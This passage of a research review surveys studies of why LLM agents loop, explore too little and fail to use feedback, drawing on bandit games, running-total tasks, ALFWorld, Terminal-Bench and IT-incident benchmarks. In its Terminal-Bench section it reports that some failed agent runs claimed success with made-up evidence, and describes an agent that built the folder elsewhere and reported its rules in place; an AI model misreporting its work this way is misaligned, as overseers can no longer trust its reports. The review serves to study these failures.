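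Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best of more than 15 models on the light puzzles, solving 44% of them, compared with 82% for humans. It solved all of them when the prompt stated the rules, so its main difficulty was evidently finding the rules. The same was true in a task about installing software packages with hidden version conflicts, where stating the rules raised its success rate from 66% to 97%. In a task about running a power grid, though, stating the rules lowered its success rate from 30% to 17%, so its main difficulty there must have been something else.

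Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and labelled the problems in each, with some runs getting several labels.

| Problem | Failed runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Explored too little | 38 |
| Did not use relevant evidence it had gathered | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

A loop counter would detect at most the 13 runs with repeated invalid actions. Insufficient exploration was almost three times as common. In those runs, the agent typically settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. For example, it might switch on light 2, find that light 3 now works, and conclude that light 3 depends only on light 2. That rule is wrong if light 1 also has to be off, but it counts as a false belief only if the agent keeps following it after light 3 stops responding.

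The scaffold may be part of the reason the agent left evidence unused. It kept the agent's past actions and their results but dropped its earlier reasoning, so the agent had to work out a hypothesis from step 20 again to use it at step 21. Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to long histories instead. In the software task, Gemini succeeded in 76.7% of runs when it saw the last 100 turns, 70.0% with 150 turns and 65.8% with 200. But runs of this task ended after 120 steps, so windows of 150 and 200 turns should both have held the entire run. The four-point gap between them is probably chance, which makes the 11-point gap between 100 and 200 turns weaker evidence that long histories hurt performance.

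Models still have difficulty when they can keep their reasoning between turns. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 short text games with hidden rules and hidden goals, and let them keep their reasoning where the provider allowed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without a description of the rules and 69 with one. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, won 50 without the description. For each game, at least one human won on the first attempt.

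A scaffold can also make an agent put its hypotheses in a form it can test. *Schema* (2026) does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with unexplained rules. On one level, an agent that recorded its ideas in prose kept returning to the same rules about how the pieces connect, and took 1,219 actions to finish. An agent that used explicit geometric constraints could list the possible arrangements, and took 279. The level is only one illustration, but both agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference came from how they recorded and tested their ideas.

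### Fewer loops with wrong observations

False information might get an agent to abandon a bad move it is too sure of. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (May 2026) found signs of this in its mechanical puzzle, whose four joints lock one another in a hidden pattern. The agent has 20 moves to free one particular joint.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model received either camera images, images with depth data, or an exact written description of each joint's position. It solved 80% of the puzzles in all three conditions, but it reached that level after 11 moves with plain images and 15 with the exact description. It was wrong about the result of a move (a false belief) 21.7% of the time with plain images and 4.9% of the time with the description, even though the description gave the correct state.

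With ten runs per condition, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The researchers therefore ran a simulation with GPT-4o in which they falsified the reported result of each move with a set probability.

| Chance that a reported result was false | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.3% |
| 40% | about 66% |

Success declined again at higher noise levels. The share of runs with a loop moved in the opposite direction, falling from about 80% without noise to its lowest point when 40% of the results were false.

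This is strong evidence that GPT-4o was using accurate feedback poorly. If a joint is equally likely to move or stay put, a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 3% as much information as a reliable one. An agent that was learning the puzzle's structure from its results should have done far worse with such reports. More likely, the false reports made GPT-4o's context more varied, so it tried more moves and sometimes hit on the solution. The study did not include a player that moves at random, which would have tested this directly. The researchers controlled the noise level, but they found only a correlation between fewer loops and more success. Both models are also now old.

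In this experiment, the scaffold seems to have kept a weaker model in its loops by passing on exact, unchanging observations. The scaffold is not clearly at fault, though, because this looks like good design and would benefit a model that learned well from feedback.

### Training agents to reach new states

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward, rather than by feeding agents false information, which is not a practical remedy. The agent receives a reward for completing the task and a small penalty, γ, for every step whose observation has already appeared in the run. If a run contains L observations and n of them are distinct, the total penalty is γ(L − n). The value of γ is one fortieth of the reward for success.

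In ALFWorld, every impossible action gets the same reply, "Nothing happens." The first such reply in a run is new, so the agent is not penalized for it. Each later one brings a penalty of γ, even if the agent has tried a different impossible action. The penalty therefore discourages impossible actions in general as well as exact repeats.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with identical settings except for γ. They then tested both in household scenes that were not used in training.

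| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that returned an old observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Impossible actions per run, after the first | 10.12 | 5.09 |
| Failures followed by a possible action | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Impossible actions that had already failed in the same run | 61.7% | 54.1% |

The trained agent searched more places and attempted about half as many impossible actions. But more than half of the impossible actions it did attempt still repeated an earlier failure. The penalty seems to have taught the agent to avoid errors more than to learn from them. These results come from a single training run of a very small model, and the researchers expect larger models to have fewer of these failures in the first place.

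Results in WebShop suggest that the penalty has benefits beyond reducing repetition. After longer training, an agent with the penalty succeeded in 78.3% of the shopping tasks, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO, an earlier training method. Repetitive steps made up 40.8% of its actions, only slightly less than GiGPO's 43.3%. Some repetition is useful in these tasks, because going back to the search results is often the right step.

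### From short games to long work

Games like these are good for comparing agents. The program tracks the exact state, so researchers can count loops without judging whether an action was reasonable, and they can rerun a task with one thing changed. However, low loop rates on easy games are weak evidence that agents will rarely loop on harder ones.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much looping depends on difficulty. The agent has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Every game has a limit of 30 steps, and the prompt always lists the pages already visited. Only the distance between the pages changes. On easy games, where the shortest route is three or four links, Gemini 3 returned to an earlier page in 13% of games and still won 62% of those. On hard games, with routes of seven or eight links, it returned to an earlier page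 in 86% of games and won only 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to an earlier page in 92% of hard games. Counting every return as a loop is a loose measure, because it includes backing out of a dead end, but many of the runs were plainly stuck.

Ziomek and colleagues read 18 runs from each of the two models, and in nearly all the runs with loops, the model's reasoning acknowledged that it had been in the same place before. In one game, Gemini 3 was looking for the page on Rojhuwas, a village in India. It reasoned that the page for the nearby town of Bawal should link to the village, found no such link, and went to the page for Rewari, the district's main town. From there it chose Bawal again. It spent most of steps 8 to 30 moving between these two pages, even after noting that Bawal's page didn't link to the village. Self-monitoring requires changing course as well as noticing a loop,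 and here the model did not change course. In another game, the same model chose the link from the Parthenon to Athens at steps 9 and 15 for much the same reasons. At step 26 it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus instead and won.

Short games also leave out conditions that matter in long work. Their histories usually fit in the context window, so the scaffold rarely has to compress them. They are also too short to reliably reveal rare failures. An agent with a 0.1% chance at each step of getting permanently stuck would get through a 30-step game 97% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rate fell from 66% to 10% when Xu and colleagues gave it a harder version of their software task, from a set in which tasks often exceed 1,000 steps. The longer tasks were also more complex, so length alone may not account for the drop.

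## Experiments on how agents use the record of their own errors

In the Wikipedia game, Gemini 3 noted that it had already visited a page but then went back to it. To test how a record of past failures affects the next choice, researchers have to change that record while keeping the model and the task the same. They have done this with simple gambling games, running totals, failed solutions and notes from earlier tasks. One group also changed the model's weights during the task.

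### Copying the most frequent action

A bandit game is one of the simplest tests of learning from results. The player has several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and must collect as much reward as possible in a set number of presses. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such games to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the tests used ten buttons and 50 presses, and the prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards.

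To test how the history affects the next choice, the researchers wrote some histories themselves. Each began with random button presses, then repeated the last one up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The largest chose it 14% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected from random pressing. A model with the smallest model's bias is prone to loops because each repeat adds another example to imitate.

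*Feedback That Backfires* found that very small models became more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. The models might have misread the error message, or they might simply have copied the text of the call. To distinguish these explanations, one version of the experiment replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't report success or failure. This version still produced 83% of the increase, so most of the effect came from copying. In a program-repair task, the error message made the failed program slightly less probable, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Instructing the models not to repeat failed calls had no useful effect. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase.

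This seems to conflict with DeLoop's deletion test, in which a record of an earlier call made repeats much rarer. The likely reason is that *Feedback That Backfires* inserted failed calls that none of the models would otherwise have produced with greedy decoding. In a real run, the agent chose the failing call itself, and deleting the record puts it back in the situation where it made that choice. When *Feedback That Backfires* let its models act freely, deleting failed attempts multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

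Copying seems to be mainly a weakness of small models. *Feedback That Backfires* tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger ones copied less, as in Gemma 2.

### Correct reasoning followed by a different choice

The larger Gemma models had another problem, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness: the models settled on the best button they had found and left others untried. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 on average, and few new ones after the first ten presses. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they tried only about 2.5.

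The researchers then tested whether the 27-billion-parameter model knew better. They asked it to write out a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), calculate a score for each button and act on the scores. In the paper's worked examples, a button's score is

average payout + √(1/n),

where n is the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term favors buttons about which the player knows little. For example, a green button with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04, and a red one with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71. An untried button has an infinite score, so the method tries every button once before it repeats any.

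The model's calculations identified the right button in 87% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction). Even when they did, the model chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the right one only 21% of the time. Under the study's definitions, these two choices can differ only while some button is still untried. The gap between reasoning and action therefore came mostly from the model not trying a new button, even when its own calculation showed that it should.

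When Schmied and colleagues made the model press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, which suggests it could use results once it had them. This is evidence against the claim that agents cannot learn within a task, at least when the game is simple and its history is short. The result also fits the failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the games with hidden rules, where too little exploration was the most common problem.

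Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on the games with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the reasoning and actions that led to higher payouts. After few repetitions, the smallest model now chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after many. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised that share more, from about 50% to 70%. A failure to explore can therefore come partly from what training has rewarded. Reasoning was still important after training, since a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that reasoned before choosing.

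Evidence from newer work is limited and does not settle whether the strongest 2026 models have the same gap between reasoning and action. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B explored too little, while Qwen3-14B performed much like Qwen3-32B. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test of reasoning and action with Qwen2.5-7B and three buttons. When the model's reasoning was correct, its action was also correct 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% after. But its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% after, so this model usually failed at reasoning, before the gap could matter.

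### Errors planted in a running total

In a bandit game, the player sees how each choice turned out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) instead studied mistakes that nobody points out. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, added its value to a running total and replied with the new total.

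The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs. Its accuracy fell as the task went on, though even a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would have given about the same result, since 0.955¹⁵ is about 0.50.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they set the share of errors. The following example uses values from the study's sample dictionary to show how a planted error works.

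| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Total in the altered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 60 (planted error) |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | −4 counts as correct |

The study scores each change from the previous stated total, so a planted error doesn't by itself make the next answer wrong. On turn 3, for example, the model should start from 60 and reply −4, even though the true total is −7. If accuracy falls, the model must be doing the later steps worse.

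The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long histories. Three very large ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, so the length of the text did not explain their mistakes. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

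The models' history affected their later choices by leading them to continue the pattern of wrong answers. They received no indication that an answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned from explicit feedback.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers. These models seem to have avoided the harm by ignoring the record of their errors rather than learning from it.

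Other remedies helped less. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking it to recheck its earlier total helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the latest turns helped more. This works in this task because the latest total is all the model needs from the earlier turns, whereas an agent repairing software may need to know what it tried an hour ago.

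Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of the same problem in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that it played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are imprecise, because the search included categories such as inefficient plans, and the records don't show what would have happened without the earlier errors.

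### Failed solutions that the model has to read

Reasoning first gives less protection when the model can't ignore the failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions from strong open models. They told each model to check the solutions before writing its own. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics, 60 problems in all.

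| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are small enough that they could be due to chance, given how few problems there were. The open models had much larger drops, including Qwen3-32B, whose model family had seemed unaffected in the running-total task.

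Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests when the researchers told the model that the solution was wrong and warned it not to copy the answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution forms a tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many changes turn one solution into another. Even with the warning, new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. This resembles an agent that abandons a failed command but keeps trying variations of the same plan.

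Models did not always recover when they noticed the error. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at answers in which the model had correctly rejected the wrong solution, the Nemotron models performed about as well as they did without that solution, or better. GPT-OSS-20B still performed much worse, so better self-monitoring would solve only part of its problem. Its accuracy also declined over repeated attempts in which each answer became the draft for the next, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved it.

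Whether a model points out an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same wrong claim either in an agent's own thoughts or in text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Agents rarely rejected the claim when it was in their own thoughts, but often did when it had one of the other labels. A scaffold could therefore present an agent's conclusions to it as outside text. The benefit may be small, though, because relabelling did not improve the accuracy of final answers. The study counted only explicit rejections, and agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

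### Recovering from the same kind of error twice

Errors do not always lead to more errors in real runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs, including agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In 172 of those recoveries, the recording showed no sign that the agent had recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch pointlessly between two product pages and then choose the right product.

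If agents learn within a task, recovering from one error should help them recover from later errors of the same type. Duan and colleagues found 613 pairs of errors in which an agent had recovered from the first before making the second in the same run. The two errors were of the same type in 200 pairs, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and of different types in the other 413. Duan and colleagues conclude that an earlier recovery can help when the errors are of the same type.

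Learning would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how hard the errors are to fix. Suppose agents recover from 90% of wrong-field errors and 30% of wrong-path errors, and never learn. Most first recoveries would then be from wrong-field errors, and agents would also recover from 90% of the wrong-field errors that followed. A better test would compare recovery rates for the first and second errors of each type, including cases where the agent did not recover from the first. In all 200 same-type pairs, the agent repeated a type of error it had already recovered from, so if it learned anything, it learned more about fixing that type of error than avoiding it.

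### Real and corrupted lessons from earlier tasks

Some scaffolds save experience from finished tasks and add it to the prompt for a new one. The experience may be raw (the step-by-step record of an earlier run) or condensed into general lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kind agents use by corrupting one kind and leaving everything else unchanged. If an agent performs the same after the text has lost its meaning, it probably wasn't relying on that meaning.

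The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also removed the text of the lessons, damaged parts of it, or replaced it with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols. For example, they replaced a lesson about looking up a person's exact name when search results were ambiguous with "Literature contains various genres and styles."

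The tests covered four scaffolds and nine sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 78.4% of tasks with its experience intact. Replacing its reference records of earlier runs with unrelated records cut success to 47.8%, but replacing its lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%. Similarly, shuffling the steps in GPT-5.2's own earlier records cut its success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while corrupting its lessons had small and inconsistent effects. Corrupted lessons also had fairly little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the pattern isn't limited to old or small models.

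Agents can evidently change their behaviour in response to detailed text about past actions, which is evidence against a general inability to learn from context. The evidence on learning from failure is weaker, because the raw records came from successful runs, while the lessons came from both successes and failures. Imitating a past success may be easier for an agent than avoiding a past mistake. The experience also came from other tasks, and a lesson about what has just failed on the present task may be more useful, as DeLoop's one-line records of earlier calls were.

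Agents could be using lessons without the tests showing it, because the tests mostly compare success rates, and lessons that help on some tasks and hurt on others could leave the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues describe cases where agents did worse because they followed a lesson. In one, a shopper wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order, including shipping. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent wrongly reported $2,126.32 from the order list. Without the lesson, it opened the details of a cancelled order and correctly reported $365.42. The tests could also miss small effects. On HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with intact lessons and between 47% and 56% with the altered ones, but with 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be chance.

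The researchers offer three reasons for the weak effect: many lessons are vague, models give more weight to the current run than to stored lessons, and some questions need no outside experience. On two sets of factual questions, corrupting the raw records made little difference either. A follow-up from the same group, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), changes when the agent sees its experience, letting it call on that experience during a task when needed. The results suggest that timing matters as well as content.

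### Changing the weights during a task

If models make poor use of text in their context, training on that text during the run might work better. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called agentic test-time training. Each run gets an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Every five steps, the system adjusts the adapter to make a piece of text from the run more probable. The text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation or a summary of the run so far. The adapter resets when the run ends.

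This training doesn't take into account whether an action worked. If the agent keeps trying to pick up an object it can't carry, training on its own text makes another attempt more likely. The agent then writes the same thing again, and this becomes the next training text. Updating the weights can therefore strengthen a loop just as copying from the context can, and the change lasts even if the original text is no longer in the context.

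Repetition in the training text is a warning sign of a failing run. The researchers compare each new piece of text with every earlier one and divide the number of distinct words the two share by the total number of distinct words across both. For example, "take soapbar 4 from countertop 1" and "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1" share five of six distinct words, a score of 0.83. In failed runs, this score rose early and stayed high, while successful runs kept producing less repetitive text.

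Skipping every repetitive update would also discard any new facts in it, so Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of the repeated parts instead. Each token receives the weight

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f)),

where f is the highest number of times that any three-token sequence containing it has appeared in earlier training text. A token from a sequence that has appeared four times gets a weight of 0.2. A new object's name keeps its full weight of 1, even in a familiar sentence.

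The table gives success rates averaged over three runs of each test. In ALFWorld, the training text was the agent's own output for Qwen3.5-9B and summaries for Gemma 3 12B. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software repair test, the training text was summaries.

| Test and model | No updates | Updates at full weight | Updates with repeats reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
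| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B | 22.4% | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.6% | not given | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-27B | 57.8% | not given | 62.7% |

In ALFWorld, reducing the weight of repeats beat full-weight updates in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of training text, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But full-weight updates beat no updates in seven of the nine and were less than a point worse in the other two. So full-weight updates can strengthen a loop, but this did little damage on average. The problem is clearer in the failed runs, where full-weight updates moved the model's output probabilities much further from the original's.

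Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 49.3% of ALFWorld tasks when Wang and colleagues put the summaries in its prompt, and in 54.3% when they used the same kind of summary to train the adapter. This fits the view that models use text in their context poorly, though the summaries also gave the agent little new information, because they described a run it could already read.

The adapter may also have helped by making the agent's actions more varied, apart from any learning. The actions differed more between reruns, and the adapter mostly changed decisions that the original model was uncertain about. Variety alone can break a loop, as the false observations in the mechanical puzzle seemed to do. Comparing the adapter with small random changes to the weights would help separate the two explanations.

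In one example from the study, Qwen3.5-9B had to put two bars of soap in a bin. The original model and a version with an adapter acted identically through step 8, when each tried to pick up the second bar while holding the first and got the reply "Nothing happens." The original model then put the first bar back on the countertop, picked up the second, put that back too and repeated the cycle until step 50 without ever going to the bin. The version with the adapter took the first bar to the bin at step 9, returned for the second and finished at step 14. On the default schedule, the adapter's only update before the runs diverged came at step 5, so it could not yet have learned from the failed pickup.

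The benefit also depended on the model and the length of the task. Qwen3.5-4B rarely succeeded in ALFWorld with or without updates. Qwen3.5-27B gained little there because it seldom got stuck. It gained 4.9 points on SWE-bench Lite, where runs were longer and its training text was about six times as repetitive.

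## Coding and IT agents that retry fixes that do not work

Coding and IT agents usually work through a command line, where the same idea can be written as hundreds of different commands. An agent with a wrong diagnosis can therefore stay stuck for dozens of steps while hardly ever repeating a command exactly. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected runs of this kind from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that a program scores only by the final result.

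### A missing program mistaken for missing permission

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the folder /srv/shared and set rules for who could use it. It started with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights.

| Step | Agent's reasoning | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creating the folder requires administrator rights | Create /srv/shared using sudo | sudo: not found |
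| 2 | It seems to lack those rights | Create /srv/shared without sudo, then add a user group using sudo | sudo: not found |
| 3 | It isn't allowed to create /srv/shared | Create /tmp/srv/shared without sudo, then add the group and two users using sudo | sudo: not found |
| 4 | It can't create folders in /srv or /tmp, so it will add the group and users without sudo | Same command as in step 3 | sudo: not found |

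The reply meant only that sudo was not installed. The agent should have dropped its diagnosis after step 2 at the latest. The command in that step joined two parts with "&&", which runs the second part only if the first succeeds. The error came from the second part, so the first part had already created the folder that the agent then concluded it could not create. Listing /srv would have shown the folder.

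Instead, the agent built the folder inside its own home directory and applied the rules there. Its final check showed that the rules were in place, but on a folder under /root owned by the user "root". Root is the administrator account, so the agent had full rights from the start and never needed sudo.

In another run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed silently at step 2, and it took the empty reply to mean success. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder and saw its first error at step 23. Checking which folder it was in would have helped before then, but better use of feedback would not have, because there was no error message to learn from.

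### How failed runs differ from successful ones

Zhao and colleagues compared 1,184 failed runs with 610 successful ones. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and human annotators checked and finalised them. For each failed run, they marked three steps: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). These runs had a median length of 27 steps.

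They also recorded what the agent mostly did after the point of no return.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Ran checks that could no longer help | 28% | 15% |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% |

Two ways of persisting with a failing approach, repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach, together dominated 39% of the failed runs and accounted for 68% of the wasted steps. These figures describe runs that were already lost, so repetition did not necessarily cause 39% of the failures. However, the dataset leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may well include some of the longest loops.

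The most common cause of the decisive error was an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment (30.7%). Misread output accounted for 4.4%, and continuing despite contrary evidence for 4.1%. So most decisive errors did not begin as false beliefs held against evidence the agent had already seen. These categories can overlap, though. The researchers classify the sudo run as an unchecked assumption, even though it began with a misread error message.

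Visible errors were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents acted on at least one error in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on an error than on seeing it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in how often agents acted, because only failed runs had a cutoff. In those runs, a response counted only if it came before the point of no return, and the first visible error often came after that point.

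Better self-monitoring might not have saved many of these runs. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each run was already past the point of no return. It detected 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The requirements helped because many errors are visible only to someone who knows what the result should be. The model rarely raised an alarm before the point of no return. If a separate model that didn't make the plan usually misses the problem, asking the agent to review its own work is unlikely to be enough.

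Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, measured repetition more directly. They studied 120 runs, 40 from each of three software repair agents, and labelled by hand how each step related to the next. They counted a repetition when an agent took the same action twice in a row with the same parameters and no new effect, such as rerunning a test without changing the code. They also recorded how often a result had little or no effect on the agent's next action.

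| Agent | Repeated actions: successful / failed runs | Results with no influence: successful / failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% / 11.3% | 0.9% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% / 1.3% | 2.7% / 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% / 7.3% | 21.7% / 27.2% |

Exact repeats were uncommon, but all three agents made them more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the sample included only about ten successful runs per agent. The rule for identifying repeats compares only neighbouring steps, unlike DeLoop's rule.

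RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, often wrote that its last fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without considering why the last one had failed. In one run, it wrote at step 5 that its fix had passed all the tests. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one by mistake, and at step 6 it wrote that its earlier fixes had not worked. It already had the correct fix but kept going until step 38.

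RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, the agent's limit, and its successful runs averaged 22. Task difficulty may explain this gap. Zhao and colleagues report that *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs and found that longer runs were more likely to succeed once difficulty was taken into account. Gathering context and testing a fix both take extra steps, and both were more common in successful runs.

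Repeated actions can also be a sign of careful work. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) covers 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks by four models in two scaffolds. Its measures include how many times an agent returned to an earlier action. These measures differed clearly between solved and unsolved tasks for most of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which tested its patches in several rounds even when they were correct.

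In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. This separates length from wasted effort, because 50 failed attempts at a simple step do not make the task longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

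A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories, which can overlap:

- undetected changes or errors in the environment
- misunderstood instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- accumulated earlier errors
- memory limits
- forgotten constraints

Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. HORIZON has no category for repetition, so a repeated mistake could fall under several headings. For example, HORIZON classes it as an environment failure when a command fails with "permission denied" and the agent continues as if it had worked. The experts who labelled a test set of 40 runs agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the boundaries between categories are uncertain.

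### Repetition in IT incidents

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, treats repetition as a separate failure. Researchers derived its 14 failure types from more than 1,600 runs in seven agent frameworks. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines one of these types, "step repetition", as needlessly redoing completed steps without new context. It defines another, "unaware of termination", as failing to recognise that the stopping conditions have been met, which leads to unnecessary loops.

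IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley applied MAST to 310 runs of ITBench, in which an agent investigates failures in a company's computer systems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three models, including recall, the share of an incident's true causes that the agent identified.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure types per failed run | Typical problems |
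|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | Accepted a diagnosis without checking it properly |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Stopped too early or did not know when to stop |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | Lost track of earlier conversation in 24% of runs |

Step repetition did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues consider most of this repetition harmless, because an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering.

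That explanation may not fit these runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used the same benchmark and three models, describes an agent that worked from saved snapshots of each incident. If the 310 runs used the same setup, the data never changed, and a repeated query could not have shown a service recovering. The agent may have repeated queries to recover details it had lost, or the repeats may have been wasted steps that did not affect the answer.

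Failing to recognise when to stop was more closely associated with failure. For Kimi K2, it was 43% more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and stopping too early was 46% more common. Kimi K2 also drifted off the task in about a quarter of its failed runs. After a minor tool error, it often abandoned the incident and started debugging its own investigation scripts.

Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B often took a different step from the one they had settled on in their reasoning. This mismatch appeared in 92% of Kimi K2's failures and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the sudo run, the agent likewise decided to stop using sudo and then used it again.

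### Stuck detectors, turn limits and outside control

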